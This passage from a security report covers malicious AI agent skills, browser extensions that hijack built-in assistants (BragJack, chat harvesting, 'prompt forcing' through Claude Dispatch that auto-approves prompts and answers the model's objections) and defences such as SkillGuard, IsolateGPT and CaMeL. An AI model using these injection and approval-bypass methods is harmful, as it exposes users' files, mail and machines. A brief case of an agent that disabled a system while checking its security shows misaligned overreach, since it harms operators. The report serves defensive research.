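The list could identify components by hash, which would also catch exact copies under other names. But an attacker can get a new hash by changing one character, so the registry would need to look for close copies too. A host assistant also cannot stop a separate program that the component has already started, or recover a stolen password, so users of the Paperclip skills would still have had to check their machines and replace their credentials.

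Remote removal also gives whoever controls the list power over other people's software. A mistake could disable a tool that thousands of people need, and some of the skills that registries removed after Liu and colleagues' study were probably harmless. An attacker who took over the list could switch off a security tool. A host assistant could reduce the damage by disabling a component without deleting it, telling the user why, and letting the user or an administrator restore it.

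## Browser extensions that take over a browser's assistant

A skill usually gets all the access its host assistant has, regardless of its description. Browser extensions are more restricted, because each must declare the permissions it needs and the browser blocks anything else. This makes them a good test of how well declared permissions protect a user who also has an AI assistant in the browser. In September 2026, the security researcher Gal Weizman and his company, Forever Security, published an attack called BragJack, which let a single extension with two ordinary permissions take over the assistants in five browser products.

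### What extensions and assistants may do

An extension's publisher lists its permissions in a manifest file. Some permissions cover functions, such as filtering network traffic, and others name the websites where the extension may work. The browser warns the user about the more sensitive permissions at installation. An extension with permission to change a site's pages can also read them.

According to Unit 42, an extension is meant to have more privilege than the web pages it works on and less than the browser. It should be able to alter a page but not control other extensions or the browser's own components.

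A built-in assistant often has much wider access than an extension. Depending on the product, it can see open tabs, take screenshots, read files on the computer, use the camera and microphone, or click and type on websites where the user is logged in. Someone who installs an ad blocker does not expect the ad blocker to have the same access.

### Extensions that record conversations

An extension can collect a user's conversations with a chatbot using only its own access. In December 2025, Koi searched for extensions that could read AI chats and send them elsewhere. Urban VPN Proxy, a free VPN (a service that hides the user's internet address), appeared near the top of the results. It had more than six million users on Chrome and a 4.7-star rating from 58,000 reviews. It also had Google's "Featured" badge, which meant it had passed a manual review.

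The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) lists eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, whose users had their conversations collected by the extension Urban VPN Proxy. Schneier on Security's *Urban VPN Proxy Surreptitiously Intercepts AI Chats* quotes Koi's finding that the collection was on by default and continued when the VPN was off. Users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. According to Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025), the conversations went to a data broker.

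Three related extensions did the same. The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* gives user numbers for all four on the Chrome and Edge stores. These total just over eight million, though anyone who used two of the extensions would be counted twice.

The publisher had disclosed the collection, but in a way few users would have noticed. CyberInsider reported that the privacy policy described the data practices in legal detail, but the in-product notices did not make clear how much the extensions took from AI chats or why. People who had installed the extensions before July 2025 received the new code in an automatic update, without a chance to consent. Malwarebytes described such collection as "technically disclosed" but far outside what users expect.

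The extensions were still in both stores when CyberInsider published its report. By 18 December, according to Malwarebytes, Urban VPN Proxy was apparently no longer in the Chrome store but was still in Microsoft's. Other publishers have continued the practice. In June, G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) warned that some extensions for AI users were stealing conversations, and cited an estimate of 115 million users for all AI-related Chrome extensions.

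In the Urban VPN case, the browser's permission system worked as designed, since the extension read web pages it had permission to read. But a permission allows an action for any purpose, so a publisher can start passing on chats without requesting a new one. A narrower permission that kept the extension off chatbot sites would have prevented it from reading what users typed there.

### Typing in the user's place

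An extension with access to a chatbot's page can also write in the prompt box. The browser-security company LayerX demonstrated this against ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek, as SecurityWeek reported. LayerX's extension entered prompts that told the chatbot to provide sensitive data and send it out. It needed no special permissions beyond the ability to run scripts on the page.

An extension that takes over a browser's assistant can do more than record the conversation. If the user has connected a mailbox to the chatbot, the extension can prompt the chatbot for information from emails that have never appeared on the page.

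The model also has little chance of detecting this kind of prompt injection, because the text arrives as the user's own message.

### The five assistants in BragJack

BragJack targeted assistants that can act in the browser. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that all five products have a similar design. A model on the company's servers decides what to do, and a component in the browser carries it out. The component accepts commands only from one trusted web page run by the company.

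Extensions are allowed to alter web pages, however, and Weizman's extension could influence the trusted page. The component then could not distinguish the extension's commands from the company's. The extension's two permissions, to change web pages and to modify network traffic, are common in ad blockers.

The Hacker News published Forever Security's list of what the extension reached in each product:

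| Product | What the extension could reach | CVE number | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | CVE-2026-0628 | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history, control of the agent | None | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | CVE-2026-55945 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | None | $900 |
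| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | None | $600 |

In Chrome, the extension used the Gemini panel's powers directly rather than controlling the agent, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests would have given no protection. According to Unit 42's account of the flaw, extensions are allowed to alter the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, where it has no special powers. They could still interfere with the site when Chrome loaded it in the assistant panel, where Chrome gave it access to files, the camera and other functions. The user only had to open the panel for the attack to work, and Chrome did not ask before the camera came on.

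In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension worked through the agent instead. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that the demonstrations included making an agent summarise a user's emails and send them out. Comet was vulnerable to both methods, and the researchers considered it the worst case.

### Patches and severity

The Chrome flaw was the oldest. Unit 42 reported it to Google on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026 in version 143.0.7499.192. Weizman made it public in March under the name GlicJack. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July in version 150.0.4078.48.

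Trent reports patches from Google and Microsoft but only bounties from the other vendors. A bounty suggests that a company accepted the report, but does not show that it fixed the problem. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome also rest on Forever Security's own account. The company said it earned about $20,000; its individual figures total $20,500.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the Chrome flaw 8.8 out of 10, while the Edge flaw has a rating of 4.2. The difference is consistent with the table, which shows that only the Chrome attack reached files and the camera.

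What an attacker gains from controlling an agent depends on the extension's existing permissions. An extension with access to every website can already read the user's webmail, so the agent mainly saves the attacker work. If the extension can access only the assistant's own site, controlling the agent may give the attacker access to every other site where the user is logged in.

Nobody has reported a BragJack attack outside the researchers' tests, and the attacker must first get an extension into the victim's browser. This makes the attack harder, but Unit 42 points out that attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent malicious updates to their existing users. Microsoft, which studied fake AI-assistant extensions, saw some agentic browsers download them without the user's explicit approval.

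### A route with no permission to refuse

LayerX found another way to control Claude in Chrome, which is itself an extension. The extension accepted messages from scripts running on a trusted site without checking who had put them there. According to LayerX, any other extension could therefore give Claude instructions, even one with no special permissions. Users who read such an extension's permission list before installing it would not have seen the risk.

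Anthropic told LayerX it already knew about the problem and would fix it in the next version. LayerX says the fix was partial and the flaw could still be exploited.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reached a similar diagnosis from attacks that spread false information and leaked data between websites. It attributes the vulnerabilities to inadequate isolation and compares them to flaws that web developers spent years learning to prevent. Checking who sent a command is a familiar engineering task, and developers can do it without first solving prompt injection.

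### From a web page to another computer

An extension with access to one website can also reach the user's computer outside the browser. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, 4 November 2026) describes an attack through Claude Dispatch. This feature lets people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an application whose agent can run commands on their computer. Dispatch was available from any logged-in session on claude.ai, so an extension that could control that website could also send tasks to the desktop agent.

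In Weizman's test, the extension sent four prompts he had written in advance and automatically clicked the "Allow" buttons on the web page. When Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, the extension followed with a reassuring message written as if by the user, and Claude went ahead. The package only opened the Calculator program, but this showed that the extension could get code to run outside the browser. In this technique, which Weizman calls "prompt forcing", the attacker controls the channel for the user's messages, reads the model's replies and answers its objections.

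The extension and the desktop agent could be on different computers. An employee might have a malicious extension on a home computer and be signed in to the same personal Claude account there and on a work laptop. The attacker could then run code on the laptop, even if the employer had banned all browser extensions on it.

Weizman reported the flaw to Anthropic on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman argues that this won't fix the underlying problem, because Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine. He says the same attack works there, but leaves the wider implications to a later post. Forever Security sells security products to companies, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as broad.

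### What a permission list leaves out

Li and colleagues' two sets, *D* for declared actions and *A* for those open to the assistant, show why enforcing an extension's permissions is not enough. The browser limits what the extension does directly to *D*. But if the extension can send commands to the assistant, its real reach is

*D* ∪ *A*ₑ,

where *A*ₑ is the part of *A* that the extension's commands can set off. In the Chrome attack, *D* covered web pages and network traffic, while *A*ₑ included the user's files and camera. The assistant's component was a confused deputy, and the extension never had to break the browser's rules about its own permissions.

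Restricting an extension's permissions helps only if it removes the extension's access to the assistant. Denying an extension access to claude.ai would have blocked the Dispatch attack, but LayerX's attack needed no special permission that a user could refuse.

The warning at installation also goes out of date. A user might let an extension change pages on a chatbot's website, then a month later connect a mailbox and a desktop agent to the chatbot. The extension can now reach far more than before, although neither its code nor its permissions have changed. Pinning the version or comparing hashes would not detect this. The browser cannot easily warn the user either, because the connections belong to the chatbot account.

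The assistant's developer is in a better position to act because it can keep extensions away from any page that sends commands to the assistant and verify the sender of each command. Requests for approval need the same protection. In the Dispatch test, the "Allow" buttons gave the user no control because they were on a page the extension controlled. The extension could not have reached a request shown in a window on the computer that was about to run the command.

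Until developers make these changes, users can keep a separate browser profile without extensions and use AI assistants only there. This works only if they also sign out of the assistant's website in their everyday profile, where an extension could otherwise use the open session.

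## Permission scoping and isolation

Permission scoping restricts each component to the files, tools and network destinations its stated task needs. Isolation separates components from one another and from the rest of the computer. Both can stop an attack that every scanner has missed, because neither depends on recognising the component as malicious. Browsers enforce the permissions an extension declares, although the extension can still use an assistant's wider access. Many skills and local MCP servers run without any enforced limit.

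### The basic rule

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, defines a malicious plugin as one that performs operations outside its declared permissions. The rule for an acceptable component follows from this. Let *P* be the set of permissions that a component *p* declares, *B*(*p*) the operations it performs when it runs, and π(*o*) the permissions that an operation *o* requires. The component keeps to its declaration if

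⋃ π(*o*) ⊆ *P*, with the union taken over every *o* in *B*(*p*).

A component must declare every permission its operations require. If a weather tool declares access to only one forecasting service, a request to that service passes the check, but an attempt to open a local file fails.

A reviewer rarely sees all of *B*(*p*), since a test run may not meet the condition that triggers a harmful step. A host assistant can avoid this problem by checking each operation just before it runs and refusing any whose π(*o*) is not within *P*. The component then cannot reach anything beyond its declared set, a guarantee that *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) calls capability confinement.

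A component that declares every possible permission always satisfies the rule. Someone therefore also has to compare *P* with what the component is for.

### Declarations without enforcement

An add-on's declared permissions limit what it can do only if the host assistant enforces them. ChatGPT plugins had such a limit in 2023, because ChatGPT could call only the operations listed in a plugin's files. Skills have an optional field, allowed-tools, where the publisher lists the tools a skill may use, but the standard does not require host assistants to enforce that list.

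Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field that declares a skill's tools when authorising a tool, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it. The same skill could pass a review in Claude Code and then run with more tools in an agent that a company built with the SDK. Li and colleagues consider an ignored declaration worse than none because it gives users false confidence.

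OpenClaw had a similar gap when Ge examined its code in March 2026. Publishers declared permissions in a skill's metadata, but OpenClaw did not check them against the skill's behaviour.

A sandbox can restrict a skill even if the publisher never had to declare what the skill needs, but without that declaration it is hard to tell whether the sandbox is strict enough.

### Clean Minutes with enforced permissions

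Clean Minutes, the meeting-notes skill, writes good minutes and then runs a script that sends the whole transcript folder to its publisher. Suppose the host assistant enforces these permissions:

| Type | Clean Minutes may | Clean Minutes may not |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read Tuesday's transcript and write to the minutes folder | Read the salary notes, or change settings and memory |
| Tools | Use the file tools and run its own archive script | Send email or run other programs |
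| Network | Connect to nothing | Contact the publisher's server |

The assistant reads the transcript and writes the minutes, which are both within the permissions. It then starts the archive script, which is also allowed. The script tries to open the rest of the folder and fails, and its attempt to connect to the publisher's server fails too. The operations that broke the rule are

{read transcript, write minutes, run script, read folder, contact server} \ *P* = {read folder, contact server}.

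The project manager still gets her minutes, and the salary notes stay on her laptop.

Each limit blocks a leak that the other would allow. If the skill were only kept out of the folder, it could still send Tuesday's transcript over the network. With only its network access blocked, it could copy the salary notes into the minutes, which she might then email to the whole team.

The publisher could also declare network access. The rule would then permit the connection, but a reviewer would have an obvious reason to question it, since turning a local transcript into minutes does not require contacting the publisher.

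### SkillGuard: permissions tested on tampered skills

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a permission manifest, a file that lists what the skill may do. An entry can allow an action, block it or require the user's approval, and can restrict the action to certain folders. Before a command runs, a separate language-model agent reads the command and any scripts it uses to work out which permissions they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

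In one test, a skill for editing Word documents contained a false backup step like the one in the PowerPoint attack. The manifest allowed the skill to read files but not to post data to the web. SkillGuard detected that the backup script needed the missing permission and blocked the script.

The team tested 50 skills on three agents, each running a fairly small model. Some of the added instructions blended in with a skill's normal work, while others were blunt. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

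| Agent | Blended-in attacks that succeeded | Blunt attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 108 → 100 of 124 |

SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful attacks, but more than half of the blended-in attacks on Gemini CLI still worked. Pan and colleagues conclude from these failures that some high-risk permissions need finer limits, such as a list of approved values. The agents also used 24.7 per cent more tokens on average.

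The test also gave SkillGuard an advantage it would not always have, because the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean versions of the skills and the attacker could not change them. These conditions resemble an attack on a skill whose permissions someone has already reviewed, whereas a publisher who intends harm from the start writes both the skill and its manifest.

### An email skill that has to send

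Clean Minutes is an easy case because it needs no network access. An email skill needs permission to send messages, but that permission alone would also allow the skill that blind-copied a stranger.

A recipient limit allows a message to be sent only if the user has approved everyone the skill tries to send it to. If the user approved only a client, a message with a hidden copy to the skill's publisher is blocked. The check has to happen at the point where the message is sent, because a malicious server such as postmark-mcp can add a recipient after the model has written its tool call.

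An agent can send the wrong data even to an approved recipient. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. An instruction hidden in a log file gets the agent to add passwords from a settings file to the report. A limit on recipients doesn't block the email, because the user asked the agent to email that teammate.

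To stop this, the host assistant has to track where the contents came from. One way is to give each piece of data *v* a set *A*(*v*) of people who may receive it. When the agent combines two pieces, only people in both sets may receive the result:

*A*(*v*₁ + *v*₂) = *A*(*v*₁) ∩ *A*(*v*₂).

A message *m* may then leave only if *T* ⊆ *A*(*m*). Suppose the user and the teammate may see the report, but only the user may see the passwords. Once the agent combines them, only the user may receive the result. The three kinds of limit give different answers:

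| Message | Permission to send | Recipient limit | Data-flow limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the teammate | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same report with a hidden copy to the publisher | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Report to the teammate with passwords added | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

### Which limits apply to what

Host assistants already have some of these controls, but a limit on one component is different from a limit on the whole agent.

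OAuth scopes limit what software can do with an online account. If a token only allows software to read a calendar, the calendar service rejects an attempt to delete an appointment. Because the service enforces this limit, it applies to a remote MCP server even if the server's code is malicious. But a scope usually covers a type of action rather than a purpose, so a server with permission to read mail may be able to read all of it. Scopes also do not control where data goes after the service releases it.

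| Control | What it restricts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes | Actions on an online account | One connection and whatever uses its token |
| The allowed-tools field in Claude Code | Tools | One skill |
| Claude Code's isolation modes | Files and network access | The whole agent |
| OpenClaw's Docker sandbox | Files outside the workspace | The whole workspace |
| Hooks in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | Whatever the hook's author chooses to check | Every tool call in a session |

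Whole-agent limits are simpler to enforce, but they have to allow everything the most demanding component needs. If a user allows network access for a weather skill, Clean Minutes can use it too unless the sandbox allows only the forecasting service's address. Claude Code's isolation modes are also optional, so they protect only users who turn them on.

A hook is a command that the host assistant runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. Pan and colleagues built SkillGuard entirely from hooks, so they could add it to three agents without changing the agents' code. Attackers can also use hooks. According to Li and colleagues, Check Point found that a malicious code repository could add its own hooks to Claude Code and run commands before the user saw the prompt about trusting the project. Components therefore must not be able to change the settings that enforce permissions.

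OpenClaw's sandbox was still optional in March 2026, and Ge found several other weaknesses:

- The main limits on the agent's behaviour were in SOUL.md, a text file that the model reads and that a prompt injection can override.
- A skill that needed the projects folder could also read the memory folder, because OpenClaw did not divide up the workspace.
- A compromised agent could change or delete its own logs.

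Deng and colleagues add that users could switch off both the sandbox and the check on plugin signatures.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox and restricts its outgoing connections. IronClaw puts untrusted tools in separate containers, lets them contact only approved addresses, and keeps credentials outside the containers. IronClaw's permissions are still coarse. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) counts four of them, covering actions such as reading workspace files and calling tools.

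Qu and colleagues rate both products as only partial protection against malicious components. A sandbox cannot stop a component from misusing access it legitimately has.

### IsolateGPT: a separate assistant for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) keeps add-ons apart by giving each one its own language model, memory and process, together called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an add-on and passes it the data it needs, with the user's permission.

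Apps cannot communicate directly with each other. If an email app needs a file from a cloud drive, it requests a function from the hub that can provide the file. Ordinary code, with no language model, carries the messages and rejects any in the wrong format. The user then approves the exchange. The hub plans the task before the request runs, so it can warn the user when an app requests something outside the plan.

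In one demonstration, a malicious ride-hailing app instructed the model to add $10 to every fare from a rival app. The attack worked when both apps shared a context, but in IsolateGPT the instruction never reached the part of the system that handled the rival's fares.

IsolateGPT and a similar system without isolation, both using GPT-4, were tested against 1,598 attacks. The attacks succeeded 20.2 per cent of the time on the system without isolation. On IsolateGPT, 7.6 per cent reached a permission request, and each of those requests included a warning. Even a user who approved every request would therefore have been exposed to far fewer attacks.

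Both systems gave equally correct answers on the tasks that used apps. IsolateGPT added less than 30 per cent to the response time for about three-quarters of the requests, but it was much slower when several apps were involved:

| Type of request | Without isolation | With IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps working separately | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
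| Several apps sharing data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

The isolated system cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of the requests. The prototype started every spoke from scratch, so a finished product could probably reduce the delay.

IsolateGPT assumes that apps may be malicious, but protects only what is outside them. It would have stopped the fact-of-the-day server from using WhatsApp without permission. It would not stop Clean Minutes from keeping a transcript the user gave it, or an email app from misusing the mailbox it manages. The hub's warnings also rely on app descriptions that someone has already vetted.

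### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from the material the agent reads. Qu and colleagues explain that CaMeL derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. It then tracks the data passing through those calls and applies rules about where the data may go.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the venue in Priya's latest email and add it to the calendar. The plan is to fetch the email, extract the venue and create an appointment. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the assistant won't forward it, because the plan has no such step and the email cannot add a tool call. The email can still supply a false venue.

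This is a form of information-flow control, which Bastys and colleagues used to stop IFTTT applets from leaking photos. Qu and colleagues say CaMeL fully protects against outside text adding actions and against data flowing to a forbidden destination. Such guarantees do not depend on the model spotting an attack.

CaMeL assumes that tools do what they claim. If a calendar tool secretly copies each appointment to its publisher, the data leaks even if the plan is correct. Skills also fit awkwardly into this design because their text is meant to influence the plan. Many skills would be of little use if CaMeL excluded that text from planning, but a malicious skill could add its own steps if CaMeL trusted the text as much as the user's request.

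The protection also limits what an agent can do. An assistant cannot fully plan its response to a request such as "deal with whatever this email asks" before reading the email. Qu and colleagues consider this loss of usefulness the main drawback of strict separation, and warn that relaxing the separation brings back the risk of prompt injection.

Neither permissions nor data tracking can guarantee good advice. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that reviews a paper and gives it a better rating because the text praises itself. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's judgement on question *q* after reading data *d*, and let δ be added material that should make no difference. They require

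*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ means adding δ to the data. No existing defence they examined guarantees this. The money-radar skill on ClawHub profited from a related weakness by steering recommendations towards its publisher's affiliate links.

### Matching actions to the request

A fixed list of permissions cannot show whether an action suits the user's task. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a skill for analysing code repositories that can also collect information about the computer and send a report to an outside address. Both actions are appropriate if the user asks for a report with those details and wants it sent, but neither is if the user asks only for a local summary of recent changes.

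They call an action *a* over-privileged for a request *q* if

the request does not authorise *a*, or the task still succeeds without *a*.

SkillScope tests the second condition by running the skill again with the action removed. One real skill, deep-work, recorded periods of focused work and charted them. When a user asked to see the last seven days, its instructions also had the agent send the report to a Telegram recipient and collect the user's command history and network settings for sending.

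SkillScope found over-privileged actions in 6,590 (9.6 per cent) of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. These actions came from the instructions in 5,541 skills and from the code in 1,498, with some skills in both groups. Many of the skills may just be carelessly written, since the definition of over-privilege does not require bad intent.

SkillScope can also repair a skill. It adds a condition to the instructions so that the agent performs an action only when the request calls for it, and it splits scripts into separate parts for separate tasks. In the test, these repairs reduced excessive actions by 88.56 per cent, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks. The analysis and repair used about 47,000 tokens per skill, and a registry would need to do them only once for each version.

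These conditions are weaker than a sandbox because the agent's model decides whether each one applies. An injected instruction might cause the model to act as if the user had asked to send the report. SkillScope also covers only behaviour visible in the skill's files or during its test runs.

### A judge between the agent and its tools

Ge proposes checking each risky tool call while the agent works. A second language model receives the user's task and the proposed call, then allows or blocks it. This check is one of four layers, along with a sandbox, narrowly limited credentials for communication between agents, and a log that nobody can edit.

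Some judges simply blocked most plugins. The others caught between 75 and 94 per cent of 120 calls by malicious plugins. They did better on prompt injections and poisoned documents, where five language models each caught at least 93 per cent. A malicious plugin is harder to judge because it does the requested work and adds something harmful.

The plugins in the test may also have been easier to catch than many real ones. In one published example, the call's arguments included the outside address. A judge given only a request to run Clean Minutes' archive script would not have seen such an address.

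Ge tried all four layers together on 50 malicious and 50 harmless calls. The system caught 96 per cent of the malicious calls, wrongly blocked 16 per cent of the harmless ones, and typically added about a second to each call. None of the malicious calls came from a plugin, and every block came from the judge. The test therefore gives little evidence of how much the sandbox would help against a malicious component.

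As with skill scanners, false alarms would outnumber correct ones, by about 16 to one if one call in 100 were malicious. The judges were also much weaker against calls written to deceive them, with three judges catching between 50 and 63 per cent of 30 such calls. Ge concludes that the sandbox should always be on and that the judge should not be the only protection.

### Users who approve by habit

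*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns that malicious skills can exploit both approval fatigue from too many permission requests and users' tendency to grant more access than necessary. Phone permission systems have the same problems.

Research has not settled how much protection a permission prompt gives. Pan and colleagues automatically approved every permission in a skill's manifest during their tests. The IsolateGPT team counted permission requests and warnings, but not how often people clicked "Allow". Neither study shows how often real users would approve a harmful request.

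Designers can reduce the number of permission decisions users have to make. The host assistant can refuse Clean Minutes network access without asking the user. SkillGuard lets a user approve an action for the rest of a session but keeps the original limits on folders and commands, so the approval doesn't widen access. IsolateGPT suggests automatically checking simple values, such as dates and numbers. It also includes web addresses, which are riskier because they can carry stolen text.

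The remaining permission prompts should name the data and its destination. Users can judge "Send the salary notes to an unknown server?" much more easily than "Run archive script?"

### Useful tasks that stop working

Narrow permissions can break legitimate work. In the SkillGuard test, Codex completed a fifth fewer tasks with the protection on. Users who encounter such failures may turn the protection off, especially if they would otherwise have to edit a manifest by hand.

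But the other two agents completed as many tasks as before, so the loss is not inevitable. A host assistant can also start with few permissions and ask for more when a task needs them. If the user wants Clean Minutes to compare Tuesday's meeting with last month's, the assistant can request that one extra transcript, which makes more sense than giving the skill the whole folder in advance.

A user can also hand over part of the decision. In Qu and colleagues' example, an instruction to follow a recipe authorises the steps in the recipe and nothing else. This is more practical for a recipe than for an email that asks the agent to send documents, because the user may not know in advance what the email contains.

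### Publishers who ask for too much

A publisher may request broad access to avoid support questions or to leave room for future features. If most publishers request access to the whole disk and an open network, a malicious publisher's request for the same access looks ordinary.

AI agents make mistakes when they choose permissions themselves. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites AuthBench, a test in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they did not. It also cites a test in which models that assigned work to other agents tended to give those agents too much access to the workspace.

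Registries could compare the permissions a skill requests with its description and with the requests of similar skills. A meeting-minutes skill that requests access to SSH keys would stand out. This comparison works only if the permissions are specific enough. Pan and colleagues' 21 types of protected resource covered all but one of the 1,408 resource references they found in public skills, which suggests that a short shared vocabulary is feasible. But one of those types covers any external service, so a skill that needs a forecasting service could also contact a server that collects passwords, unless the manifest also lists the permitted address.

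### Permissions that leak in combination

Two components can leak data together even if each stays within its permissions. Suppose a payroll skill may read salary files and write to a shared folder, while a publishing skill may read that folder and upload its contents to a public website. Neither skill can both read the salary files and publish them, but if the payroll skill leaves a copy in the shared folder, the publishing skill can upload it.

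A single agent can cause similar trouble through a series of reasonable-looking steps. When Deng and colleagues gave OpenClaw a basic request to check a system's security, it changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the system. They also describe attackers who split a harmful operation into steps that look harmless individually.

Separate contexts help when components don't need to share anything. When they do, the host assistant has to track the data from one component to the next. In the payroll example, a label on the salary files would stay with the copy in the shared folder, so the upload would fail.

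Such tracking is hard to extend to an open marketplace because someone has to write a policy for each new tool, as Qu and colleagues point out. A simpler option is the session-wide block on unapproved transfers that could have stopped Clean Minutes. An organisation could apply it only after an agent has read from its most sensitive sources, such as payroll, passwords and medical records. This would also block some harmless transfers, but it would not need a separate policy for every skill.
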